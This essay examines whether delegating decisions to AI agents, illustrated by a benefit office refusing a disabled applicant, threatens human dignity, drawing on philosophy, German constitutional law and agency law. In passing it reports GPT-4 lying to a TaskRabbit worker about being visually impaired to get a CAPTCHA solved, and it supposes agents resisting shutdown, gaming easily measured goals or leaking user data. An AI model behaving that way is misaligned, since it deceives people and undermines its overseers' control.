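# From tool to autonomous agent: what delegating decisions to AI means for human dignity

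## What changed when AI began to act, and what is meant by human dignity

Human dignity is the worth that people have simply because they are people, and it limits what others may do to them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and Germany's constitution of 1949 both open with the idea, and philosophers, lawyers and theologians have long argued over what it requires. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a new case in that debate. For decades, computers carried out steps that people had chosen. Since the mid-2020s, AI systems have been able to take a goal, choose the steps towards it and act, so an office can delegate whole decisions, including decisions about other people. Some writers think this demeans the people the decisions are about, or the people who delegate them. Others think it changes nothing of moral importance, and some think it could treat people better than many offices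 do now.

Writers on AI use several key terms loosely, so they need definitions. A tool is something a person uses to carry out steps that person has chosen. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, chooses the steps and acts on the world with little or no approval of each step. The exact boundary between the two is disputed. To delegate is to give another the authority to choose and act on one's behalf within limits. An agent's principal is the person or body it acts for. "Autonomy" is the most confusing term because engineers and philosophers use it differently. In engineering, it means the degree to which a system operates without human involvement, which does not imply free will or consciousness. Philosophers mostly mean personal autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their own life by their own reasons.

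### A benefit application

Suppose a woman with multiple sclerosis applies for a disability benefit. She can do office work on good days but cannot get down the stairs on bad days. The rules grant the benefit to people who cannot work regularly, and someone has to decide whether she qualifies.

At first the benefit office has only a spreadsheet. A caseworker reads the file and types in the hours worked, the income and a score from the medical form. The spreadsheet adds them up. The caseworker picked the figures, knows what the formula does, and can disregard the total after reading the doctor's letter.

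Later the office buys a chatbot. The caseworker pastes in the file and asks whether the applicant meets the rules, and the chatbot produces a page of reasons and then recommends refusal. Nothing happens to the applicant until the caseworker acts. But the chatbot's answer emphasizes some facts and leaves out others, and a busy caseworker may not look for the missing ones.

Then the office installs an agent. A manager instructs it once to process new applications under the rules. The agent requests the applicant's hospital and employment records and finds that a report is missing. It goes ahead without the report, classifies her as able to work regularly and sends her a refusal letter. Unless she appeals, the caseworker may never open her file.

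The letter could be word for word the same in all these offices, and correct in all of them, but the offices reached it differently. With the spreadsheet, a person judged whether this woman's bad days come often enough to count, whereas no person made that judgement about her in the office with the agent, where the manager chose a goal and a set of rules.

### How an agent works

The core of such an agent is usually a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what text comes next. On its own, the model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or post a letter. Developers therefore give it a format for requests. When the model produces a request in that format, say for the applicant's hospital records, an ordinary program runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The model then produces another request based on that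 result, and the process repeats.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide that the maker of the AI model Claude first published in December 2024, describes the cycle for developers. In the benefit office it would go roughly like this:

1. The manager gives the agent a goal and some limits: decide new applications under these rules, and spend no more than so many steps on each.
2. The model drafts a plan, such as checking identity, collecting records, comparing them with the rules and writing the letter.
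3. It sends requests to the office's software and gets results back.
4. It checks the results against the plan. The hospital has sent records from two years ago, so the plan has to change.
5. It continues, pauses to ask a person, or stops because the task is complete or the limit has run out.

Much office automation uses language models without any of this freedom. Anthropic calls a system a "workflow" when programmers have set its steps in advance, for example to sort the application by type, summarise the medical form and draft a letter, always in that order. In an agent, the model directs the process and chooses which software to use as it goes. Anthropic's guide recommends agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take, and says developers must have some trust in the model's decision-making. It also warns that errors can compound. An agent that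 gets each step right 99 times in 100 will finish a fifty-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time, if the mistakes are independent and nothing catches them.

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton, both at the University of Michigan, give the basic reason for accepting that risk (Chai and Railton, 2025). A person with a problem often cannot spell out every step beforehand, particularly when the circumstances are uncertain. An agent lets the person set the goal and the constraints and leave the means to the system. Their example is the driverless taxi. Nobody would ride in one if the passenger had to specify every movement of the car, and in an emergency the car has no time to consult anybody. But leaving the movements to the car also means giving up control over them. This loss of control comes with the freedom from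 specifying each step that people want from an agent, and better engineering can reduce it only so far before the agent turns back into a workflow.

Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree, made up of seven capacities: representing one's surroundings and one's own state; having goals; estimating the value of available actions; choosing among them; planning and monitoring oneself over time; learning when results differ from expectations; and doing all this more or less without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner has several of these to a small degree, and so does a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle. The benefit agent has them to a much greater degree. For the most part, though, people set its end goal, as the passenger sets the destination, and it is free to choose sub-goals and plans.

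A system could have all seven capacities and still not understand why a refusal matters to the woman who receives it. Nor would having them all necessarily make it a moral agent, meaning a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible. Much of the later argument depends on the difference between having these capacities and being a moral agent.

### How much people now delegate

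The fullest figures come from software development, several of them from Anthropic. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), an Infobae article on the company's share prospectus, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Engineers there increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line, and each contributed on average over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Montoro points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution or give the share of Claude's code that goes into use without a person editing it. The 90% figure is therefore good evidence that Claude does most of the writing, but it tells us little about who makes the choices.

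Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed in September 2026 that the public should be able to track how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee the agents doing it. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported the first results. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from about 1% early in the year, and worked alongside people on more than 90% of it. It did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the work. About 30,000 agents were running on the main internal platform at any one time. The company screens each of their actions before it takes effect. In August, this screening made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, which works out to more than 20,000 blocked actions that month. People cannot review a billion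 decisions one by one, so any supervision they exercise at that scale has to be of the system as a whole.

The best evidence on who decides what within a single job comes from ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished), while Claude made about 80% of the decisions on how to carry out the plan. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Experts in the subject also delegated, and their instructions led to more actions than beginners' did, about twelve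 compared with five. The study excluded sessions with no person in the conversation, which is presumably where people delegate most.

In programming, this division of labour often leaves people in charge of everything that matters, because they decide the *what* and the agent decides only the *how*. A test can show whether the code works, and few customers care which file the agent edited. In the benefit office, the *how* includes deciding whether to wait for a missing medical report and whether two bad days a week count as being unable to work regularly. Those are judgements about a person, and no automated test will show that the agent got them wrong. The figures show that people now hand over execution on a very large scale, but they do not cover decisions about people, where it is much harder to separate a goal from its execution.

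### What writers mean by dignity

Most modern accounts of human dignity go back to Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argues that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while something with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. He thought that persons have dignity because they can govern themselves by moral law. The modern idea of personal autonomy developed from this stricter idea of self-government.

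The contrast clears up a confusion about automation. The caseworker's job has a price, the wage, and something else may one day do the job as well or better, but the caseworker has no equivalent. Replacing someone in a job is therefore different from treating the person as replaceable, although an employer can do both at once.

The same book contains the rule that people should treat humanity, in their own person or in anyone else's, never merely as a means but always at the same time as an end. The word "merely" matters because people constantly use one another as means, as the applicant uses the caseworker to get a benefit. Kant's example of a violation is a borrower who promises to repay a loan without intending to. The lender could not agree to the borrower's plan if he knew what it was. By this standard, a refusal under an honest rule need not wrong the applicant. But an office that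 refused her to meet a savings target, and presented the refusal as a medical finding, would be using her merely as a means, whether it did so with a spreadsheet or an agent.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from the Latin *dignitas*, which meant a rank that senators had and slaves did not. In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012) he argues that modern societies kept the idea of high rank and extended it to everybody. Any person can now insist on treatment that once only a nobleman could, such as a proper hearing or protection from blows. Waldron's account is consistent because everyone can receive the treatment that came with high rank, even though a rank shared by all no longer puts some people above others. Courts let people speak, answer the case against them and demand reasons, and for Waldron these practices are a large part of what dignity amounts to in law. At the benefit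 office, his account therefore bears more on whether someone has to hear the applicant out before the decision than on whether she gets the money.

Stephen Darwall's central notion is respect. "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977) separates esteem for someone's merits, which people can earn or lose, from recognition respect, which means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to act. A caseworker may suspect the applicant of exaggerating, think badly of her, and still show full recognition respect by checking the suspicion fairly and letting her answer it. On this definition, respect lies in what the decider considers and how, so two identical letters can come from completely different deliberations. If software produces the letter, it is no longer obvious where the respect would be. It may lie with the people who wrote the rules, or there may be none.

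German constitutional law has turned dignity into something closer to a test. In 1956 the jurist Günter Dürig proposed that the state violates human dignity when it degrades a concrete human being to an object, a mere means, a replaceable quantity. Lawyers call this the object formula, and it draws on Kant. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court adopted it. In 1969 the court upheld a compulsory household survey but ruled that the state may not register and catalogue people in their whole personality as if they were things to inventory. In 2006 it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others.

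The formula is less precise than it looks, as the court has admitted. In a 1970 judgement on wiretapping, it observed that people are often mere objects of the law because they must comply with it whatever their own interests. The formula is therefore only a guide to where a violation might lie. An actual violation requires something more, such as treatment that calls into question in principle whether the person counts as a subject. A speeding fine issued by a computer makes its recipient an "object" in some sense, but hardly anyone thinks it an attack on human dignity. A critic who quotes the formula against the benefit agent therefore also has to explain why the agent's refusal is worse than a speeding fine.

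### Status and treatment

These accounts hold that dignity can be violated even though nobody can lose it. Both claims can be true because dignity as status differs from dignified treatment. Dignity as status is the equal worth that every person has and cannot lose. Dignified treatment means dealing with someone in a way that fits that worth, and people deny it to one another constantly. Slavery is an outrage because it denies dignified treatment to people who have full dignity as status.

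Traditions that disagree about the source of this status can still agree that people have it. Kant based it on moral self-government. Catholic teaching, as described in *Artificial intelligence and human dignity* (Anabila, 2025), bases it on the creation of every human being in the image of God. The Universal Declaration asserts it without giving a basis. The Catholic account has an advantage for the applicant's case because it does not depend on what a person can do. Accounts based on rational capacities have to explain the status of people who have lost those capacities.

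Anabila also gives a case in which the distinction matters. Police in Michigan arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. Anabila says such arrests undermine dignity because they put innocent people through humiliation, distress and loss of freedom. This is plainly true of dignity as treatment, but the arrest did not change Williams's worth. Assessing a warning that AI "destroys human dignity" therefore requires knowing which kind of dignity the speaker means. It is nearly always treatment, and then the claim depends on how a particular system treats particular people.

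### Whether the word adds anything

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in "Dignity is a useless concept", a 2003 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, that medical ethics could stop appealing to dignity. She thought such appeals were either vague restatements of more precise ideas or mere slogans. Their only content, in her view, was respect for persons or for their autonomy, which requires obtaining consent, keeping confidences and not discriminating.

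The objection is a strong one against much writing on AI. When someone complains that the benefit agent offends the applicant's dignity, the fault may be that nobody told her software would decide, that the letter gave no reasons she could contest, or that the office used her medical records without permission. Each of these faults is specific and has its own remedy. Once they have been listed, adding "and it violated her dignity" may add only emphasis. Anabila reports a principle from Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, two writers on digital ethics, that addresses much of this in terms of autonomy alone. Under this principle, people should balance the decision-making power they keep against the power they delegate to artificial agents.

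Defenders of dignity reply that some humiliations wrong people without overriding any of their choices. Adam Etinson, in "What's So Special About Human Dignity?" (2020), compares stealing a bicycle, which forces the owner to walk to the shop, with stealing a wheelchair, which forces the owner to crawl in public. Both thefts override the owner's wishes, but only the second degrades the owner, and the language of consent does not capture that difference. A caseworker in the benefit office could wrong an applicant without interfering with any of her choices, by granting her application in full, with every consent in order, but mimicking her walk to a colleague while she is still at the counter.

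This reply refutes the claim that dignity reduces to autonomy. It is weaker against Macklin's broader appeal to "respect for persons", because a follower of Macklin can say that respecting people already rules out mocking them. The two sides would then differ only in what they call the acts they both consider wrong.

The reply is also harder to apply to AI, because mockery requires someone to do the mocking and the benefit agent need not hold anyone in contempt. Whether its letter can humiliate depends on what humiliation is. Etinson explains it as a message that the victim is beneath the perpetrator, which seems to require a perpetrator with some view of their relative standing. Suzy Killmister, in *Contours of Dignity* (2020), looks instead at whether the victim loses standing in the community. A letter that wrongly labels someone a malingerer could have that effect regardless of who or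 what wrote it, and so could an arrest based on a false match.

### Whose dignity

The applicant is the obvious person to worry about. The object formula, Waldron's shared rank and Darwall's recognition respect all apply most naturally to her, because they describe what others owe a person when they hold power over her. If the agent wrongs anyone in the sense most critics mean, it wrongs the applicant.

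The caseworker no longer makes the decision. Kant's rule also covers humanity in one's own person, so someone who stops exercising judgement, or who signs whatever the screen displays, might be failing to live up to their own dignity even though nobody else has attacked it. The same worry applies to anyone who hands a choice to an agent, including an applicant who lets one fill in her form and argue her appeal. It differs from the applicant's complaint against the office because people who delegate have usually agreed to it, although this is true of fewer caseworkers than managers.

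Humanity as a whole is the hardest of the parties to describe precisely. Some writers fear that people will collectively give up governing their own affairs through a series of delegations that each seem sensible. Others fear that if machines gain the authority and standing that only people have held, the special status of being human will mean less. Either could happen even if the agent treats this applicant well and this caseworker doesn't mind losing the work.

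## How writers tell a tool from a delegate

The applicant's complaint assumes that the office has delegated the decision about her to something that is not a person. If the benefit agent is only an elaborate spreadsheet, then the manager used it to refuse her application, and she should take her complaint to the manager. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed ways to tell whether someone has used a thing or delegated to it. Their tests depend on different facts, so one system can pass some and fail others.

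### Five questions about the people involved

Five of the tests don't require a theory of what goes on inside a machine. They concern who sets the goal, who chooses the means, who can stop the action, whose authority it carries and who must answer for it.

The goal test is weaker than it looks, because a delegate can also work towards goals that somebody else set. The caseworker does, and isn't a tool in the way the spreadsheet is. People still set most of the end goals of AI agents, but that alone doesn't show that every current system is a tool. The test does pick out a system that forms or revises its own ends, as animals do. Chai and Railton see nothing in the idea of agency that rules out such a system. Fixed responses demand less thinking, but they leave an agent less able to adapt when circumstances change.

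The test closest to what most writers have in mind is who chooses the means. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) counts a generative model as a tool when people decide whether to use it, pick the model and set it a narrow task, because a person then stays largely in control. He writes that AI agents are "not mere tools, but actors". An agent asked only to arrange an overseas holiday, for example, would have to research destinations, judge which one suits the traveller's tastes and budget, book everything, arrange the visa and have the house looked after during the trip. Many of those steps depend on preferences that the traveller never stated. But choosing the means is a matter of degree, so the test doesn't separate tools from delegates cleanly. The office's chatbot also made a choice when it emphasised some facts in the file and left out others.

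The power to stop an action matters a great deal for safety, but it is a poor guide to whether someone is using a tool or a delegate. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Kolt quotes, warned about machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to interfere once they have started. He wrote that people who use such a machine had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Being impossible to stop doesn't make something a delegate, since nobody can recall a bullet and it is still a tool. A lawyer is a delegate even though the client can dismiss them halfway through a case.

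Whether a system has authority depends on the office's rules. The spreadsheet's total has no effect on the applicant until the caseworker uses the office's legal power to refuse her, whereas the agent's letter takes effect without anyone doing anything further. The same software could run under either arrangement, so this test doesn't identify a property of the machine. It also has to be combined with the test of whether the system chooses its means, because a rubber stamp carries the office's authority without choosing anything.

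Another question is who must answer for the result. Chai and Railton think that, for the near future, responsibility for AI assistants and driverless cars lies with the producer or the user. If a delegate has to be someone who can answer for their conduct, the benefit agent is not one. Yet many creatures act without being answerable. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Maud van Lier compares a cat that scratches the couch with a twelve-year-old who writes on the wall. Both act, but people hold only the child responsible, because they expect a twelve-year-old to understand why writing on the wall is wrong. Answerability therefore distinguishes moral agents from other agents, and a system that is not answerable may still have made the choice.

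### Agency without understanding

Other tests concern the system itself. One of the most permissive comes from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who wanted to discuss the harm that software does without first settling whether software has a mind. Their paper "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004) sets three conditions for agency:

- Interactivity: the system and its surroundings can act on each other.
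- Autonomy: the system can change its own state without something outside directly causing the change.
- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it learns from experience.

None of these criteria requires understanding, intention or consciousness. Whether a system meets them also depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer takes into account. One of their examples is a machine built from matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. Someone who watches a single game sees it follow fixed rules. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its rules change as it wins and loses. Someone who knows the procedure for updating the matchboxes sees only a fixed rule, so the machine no longer seems to learn.

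The benefit agent is clearly interactive, since it requests records and sends letters. It is also autonomous in this technical sense, because it can go from waiting for a report to proceeding without one, without anyone acting on it. Whether it is adaptable is harder to judge. Developers usually fix a model's internal settings before an office starts to use it, so an engineer might say that its rules never change. But if the agent keeps notes on past cases and processes them along with each new file, a caseworker who watched it for a month would see it treat similar files differently as the notes built up. Floridi and Sanders can accept both descriptions, but then whether the office has an agent or a mere mechanism depends partly on how closely someone looks at it.

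Van Lier objects that Floridi and Sanders's account of agency is far too broad. They start by defining an agent as any system that initiates a change in its surroundings, and they accept that, on this definition, a man called Jan does not differ from an earthquake. Van Lier argues that a word covering both is no more informative than "cause" or "force". That is a fair criticism of the starting definition, but Floridi and Sanders add the three conditions to narrow it, and an earthquake does not meet them all because it does not learn from its interactions.

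Nearly two decades later, Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, applied a similar thought to chatbots. He argues that people have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to understand. A language model works statistically on the form of a text, without regard to its meaning, and gets results that people get by understanding. A sea wave also affects the world, but it cannot learn to do so better, whereas a model that developers train with feedback can. Floridi thinks that past cultures met this kind of agency only in animals and other natural things, or in gods and spirits, and never in something people had made. If he is right, the benefit agent could apply every rule correctly to the applicant without understanding what a bad day is.

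Floridi's evidence included blunders that current models rarely make, such as a chatbot's failure to work out the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. Floridi's remaining argument is that a process that handles only statistical form does not understand, however good its results. Chai and Railton are more cautious. They point out that the layers of a neural network can hold higher-order patterns that work much like categories and support answers to "What if?" questions, though they call this ability still relatively shallow. Floridi's thesis may be true of today's agents, but the agents' successes and failures do not establish it.

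Van Lier denies that agency has separated from intelligence. A chatbot produces nothing until someone prompts it, and little of value unless that person picks a good prompt and checks the result. The text is therefore a joint product of the person and the chatbot, much as a scientific finding is a joint product of a researcher and the instruments. Van Lier takes the idea of collaborative agency from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who developed it for automated cars and weapons. In Nyholm's account, the machine does act, but under the supervision and authority of people. The person and the machine together are the agent in the full sense, and the person understands what is going on.

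This describes the office with the chatbot well, because the caseworker there still decides what to do with the answer. It fits the office with the agent much less well, because the manager gave one instruction to cover every new application and nobody reads a refusal before it goes out. Van Lier was writing in 2023, before such agents were common. The manager is still in charge and can withdraw the instruction, so part of the objection still holds. But van Lier's reply to Floridi depends on a person supervising the act. If the manager supplies the intelligence in this partnership, the manager applies it only to the rules, not to the details of a case, such as this woman's stairs.

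Van Lier prefers to reserve the word "agent" for something that things can be "up to", a phrase from the philosopher Helen Steward. At a minimum, an agent settles how it does what it does. An animal has to eat, for example, but it settles when, how fast and by what route. Van Lier adds Edmund Husserl's notion of "indeterminate determinability", meaning that an agent's nature, history and surroundings give it stable habits that others can learn to expect, but it can always depart from them.

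Her hardest case is the self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system proposes hypotheses, designs experiments and runs them on a robotic platform. One can call the laboratory autonomous because it does work that only researchers used to do, or call it high-level automation because its training and the reach of its robotic arm limit what it can try. Van Lier leaves the matter open. The benefit agent raises the same problem. It went ahead without the hospital report when it could have waited, and it is unclear whether that was up to the agent or was what its training and step limit would lead one to expect.

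### Acting for reasons

Many philosophers think that an agent needs more than flexible behaviour. In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), Hong Yu Wong separates two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether a system's behaviour is something it does or something that merely happens to it. If a magnetic pulse to the brain makes a person's hand rise, the movement happens to them, unlike when they raise the hand in greeting. The second question is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers seldom ask this about healthy adults because the answer is obvious, but for AI it has to come first. Wong complains that the field's standard textbook assumes that AI systems can act and doesn't defend the assumption.

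One of the two approaches to agency that Wong finds in the literature is to look for the right inner organisation, as a physiologist would. Philosophers usually require that agents act for reasons. Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the person doing it can answer the question "Why?" from their own point of view. Donald Davidson and others explained those reasons as mental states, typically a belief and a desire, that cause the action. Biologists and some philosophers look instead for central control of the body, as opposed to reflex, or for the self-maintenance of living things, which have goals of their own because they must keep themselves alive.

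Suppose someone puts Anscombe's question to the caseworker, who also went ahead without a report. The caseworker might say that the hospital had ignored two letters and the deadline was close. The benefit agent would answer just as fluently, but its answer may not describe what led to the refusal. Kolt calls it an open scientific question what "knowledge" such systems contain and whether they communicate it accurately. The agent can supply the right sort of words, but it may not have a point of view from which to give them.

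Other researchers judge a system by its behaviour. A machine passes Alan Turing's test if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Under Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them captures patterns in its behaviour that other descriptions would miss. The staff of the benefit office would probably take this stance without noticing. They would say that the agent "thinks the file is complete" and correctly predict its next step.

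Wong argues that researchers who start from human or animal architecture may exclude agents with a different one, while those who go by behaviour may see agency where there is none. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, for example, people attributed agency to moving geometric shapes. Wong thinks both kinds of evidence are necessary, and he leaves open whether AI systems are agents. His doubt came partly from chatbots' poor scores on abstract reasoning puzzles in 2023 and 2024, but we can infer little from those scores about the models of late 2026. His other reason, which has held up better, is that researchers know how developers train these systems but do not fully understand how the training produces their abilities.

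Chai and Railton stand between these positions. Their seven capacities involve inner states only in a thin sense, which concerns how a system's parts work together. They see little reason to think present-day AI agents have conscious experience. They are more open to the possibility of access consciousness, the ability to represent one's own mental states and use them to guide action, and see possible beginnings of it in systems that build models of themselves.

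Chai and Railton also link agency and intelligence much more closely than Floridi does. Every action tests the expectation behind it. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and got better as its developers removed human input. Part of the disagreement is over the word "intelligence." When Floridi denies that AI is intelligent, he means that it lacks understanding, while Chai and Railton use the word to mean flexible problem-solving.

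### The legal model of delegation

Lawyers had a detailed theory of delegation long before computers existed. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American common law, requires both principal and agent to consent to the arrangement and puts the agent under the principal's control. Kolt uses this body of law to analyze AI agents, without arguing that courts should apply it to them directly. He also draws on economists' work on what goes wrong when one party acts for another.

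The first issue is authority. A legal agent may do only what the principal has authorised, but no instruction covers everything. Kolt borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The user doesn't say which platform to use, which customers to target or what methods are acceptable. The law requires a human agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants and, in some circumstances, to ask. The benefit manager's instruction to decide new applications under the rules has a similar gap because it doesn't cover missing hospital reports. A conscientious human delegate would probably have asked about them. Kolt discusses proposals to train AI agents to stay uncertain about their principals' goals so that they ask more often.

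A legal agent also owes the principal loyalty. It may not profit privately from the principal's business, help the other side, compete with the principal or exploit confidential information. Kolt finds limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. He is more concerned that they may serve the companies that build them, for example by passing on a user's confidential data to train new models. That is a real risk for the benefit office, because its files contain medical records.

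An agent's loyalty helps the applicant less than it helps the office, which is the principal. If the office wants to cut spending, a perfectly loyal agent could be worse for her than a careless one. Kolt recognizes the general problem and argues that AI agents should serve interests beyond their users'. This aim is sensible but goes well beyond a delegate's ordinary duty, and Kolt leaves open how developers should weigh those interests when they conflict.

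The principal's limited knowledge is the problem that economists have studied most. The principal may not know beforehand what the agent can do, or be able to tell afterwards whether it did the work well. The law requires human agents to disclose important facts, but it is unclear how to apply that duty to a system when nobody can say what it "knows". The manager in the benefit office might see how many applications the agent closed each week and never learn that it closed one without a hospital report. Kolt adds that agents are likely to achieve easily measured goals at the expense of those that are hard to measure. An office can count closed files much more easily than fair decisions. But developers can design an AI agent to record everything it does, which few caseworkers manage, so what the manager knows then depends partly on whether they choose to read the records.

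An agent can also delegate to another agent. Under the common law, an agent may normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. Some AI agents can already create other agents to help them. If the benefit agent passed the hospital file to a second system for a summary, that system would select which symptoms to mention, and the manager might not know the second system existed.

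The comparison with human delegates fails on enforcement. Principals keep human agents in line with pay, supervision, penalties and the threat of disgrace. An AI agent does not, by default, value money, freedom or its reputation, so Kolt doubts that fines, prison or stigma would deter it. Developers could try to build a system that cared about its own money, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the same conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. A system that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. Rewards and threats also can't fix the many failures that come from a lack of competence, such as when an agent misjudges multiple sclerosis because its training included few illnesses that come and go.

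The applicant cannot sue the agent either, so she has to pursue the office or its supplier. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, at least "at present". Proposals to make AI systems legal persons are a separate controversy.

The claim that the agent is "only a tool" helps to keep the office responsible in court, though it may sound like an excuse when the office makes it. Kolt cites the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's point that a principal is not liable for acts that go beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. The injured person can then turn to the agent if it is human, but not if it is an AI. Applying agency law in full would therefore leave the applicant worst protected when the system had strayed furthest from its instructions.

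Chai and Railton are more hopeful about holding AI agents themselves to account, because limiting a system's resources or freedom of action would frustrate its goals, and the system could learn from that. They point out that the law already holds companies accountable, although a company has no unified mind and no moral emotions. The parallel is imperfect, since a company has money to pay compensation and managers who do not want to lose it. Chai and Railton also acknowledge that the agent can be hard to identify. A self-driving car's software runs partly in the cloud, and developers continually update or replace such systems. By the time the applicant won her appeal, the version that refused her might no longer be running.

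### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers can often avoid the choice between "tool" and "delegate" altogether. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy, in the engineering sense, as something that developers choose when they design an agent. They name five levels after the part that the user plays:

1. Operator. The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
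2. Collaborator. The user and the agent share out the planning and the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. Consultant. The agent takes the lead and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can request changes but may have no means of taking over.
4. Approver. The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password or reaches an action that requires approval.
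5. Observer. The agent works alone. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

To show that autonomy differs from capability, Feng and colleagues describe how an agent would handle the same request at each level of autonomy. The model and software stay the same, and only the agent's permission to proceed changes. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1, the user finds the reports, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages. At level 3, the agent drafts a research plan, and the user tells it to put off the statistics until they have agreed on the questions. At level 5, the user makes the request and receives a finished report.

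Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, meaning the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, for any impetus to act. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

The benefit agent falls between levels 4 and 5. It can pause to ask a person when it is stuck, but nobody has to approve a refusal. The office could lower the agent's level without changing the model. If a caseworker had to sign every refusal, the agent would be at level 4. If it also had to ask a caseworker what to do about missing evidence, it would be closer to level 3. This matters for the argument about dignity because an office cannot truthfully say that a more capable system forced it to remove people from its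 decisions. Someone chose the level, usually to save time or money, and can be asked to defend that choice.

Measuring an agent's level of autonomy is harder than choosing it. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body should certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Testers would first run the agent without help, then add human involvement until it met a set standard of success. The least involvement it needed would determine its level. But this rating would depend on the agent's capability as well as its autonomy. An incompetent agent that never consults anyone would fail the early rounds and receive a low autonomy rating, even though in use it would be refusing people's applications on its own.

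The scale also leaves out the applicant, because it describes the role of the user, who may be a manager or even another AI system. Moving from level 5 to level 4 would put a caseworker's signature on her refusal, but it would not give her a chance to speak to the caseworker or ensure that the caseworker reads the file before signing.

### One system, several verdicts

The table applies each test to the office with the agent.

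| Test | Result for the benefit agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The manager | Tool, or employee |
| Who chooses the means | The agent, including whether to wait for a report | Delegate |
| Who can stop the action | The manager can halt the system, but nobody checks each letter | Unclear |
| Whose authority | The office's, with no further human act | Delegate |
| Who must answer | The office or the supplier | Tool |
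| Floridi and Sanders's three conditions | Interactive and autonomous; adaptable on some descriptions | Probably an agent |
| Collaborative agency (van Lier) | A person supervises the system but not this refusal | Junior partner, barely supervised |
| Acting for reasons (Wong) | It states reasons, but may not have any | Open |
| Seven capacities (Chai and Railton) | Has them to a considerable degree | Agent |
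| Agency law (Kolt) | Uses discretion like a delegate; the law treats it as an instrument | Delegate in function, tool in law |
| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Between approver and observer | Highly autonomous |

The spreadsheet would count as a tool on almost every line, but the benefit agent's results are mixed. People who call the agent a tool can point to the manager's goal and the office's liability, while those who say it decides can point to its choice of means and to the letter that takes effect by itself. Both descriptions are accurate, so repeating either one will not settle the argument.

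For the applicant, the choice of means and the use of authority matter most at first, because together they determine whether any person considered her case. Answerability matters later, when she needs someone to complain to. An office could do well on answerability and badly on the other two by accepting full liability for refusals that nobody there had read. Some writers would still deny that the office had delegated anything, because pressing "start" on a machine differs from entrusting a decision to someone.

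## The view that AI is still a tool and people are the only agents

On this view, the manager of the benefit office refused the applicant and used software to do it. People who hold this view can accept that the software went ahead without the hospital report when it could have waited. But they deny that this makes it a second decision-maker, or that it relieves the people who built, bought and switched on the system of any responsibility. Some of their arguments are much better than others.

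### Switching on a machine

In *The Start Button Problem*, the legal researcher Vincenzo Calderonio (2025) begins with a test of OpenAI's GPT-4. The testers had the model ask a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to be a person with impaired vision. The testers had prompted it to reason about its answer but hadn't told it to lie. Calderonio asks whether the lie was the machine's action.

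Calderonio answers with an imaginary car factory that runs by itself after a person presses the start button. One day the robots detect that a part is missing and make a substitute from other parts. The finished car works but differs from the blueprint. He denies that the robots decided to adapt, because they were executing a program that had allowed for adaptation from the beginning. The benefit agent did something similar when it found a gap in the applicant's file and carried on.

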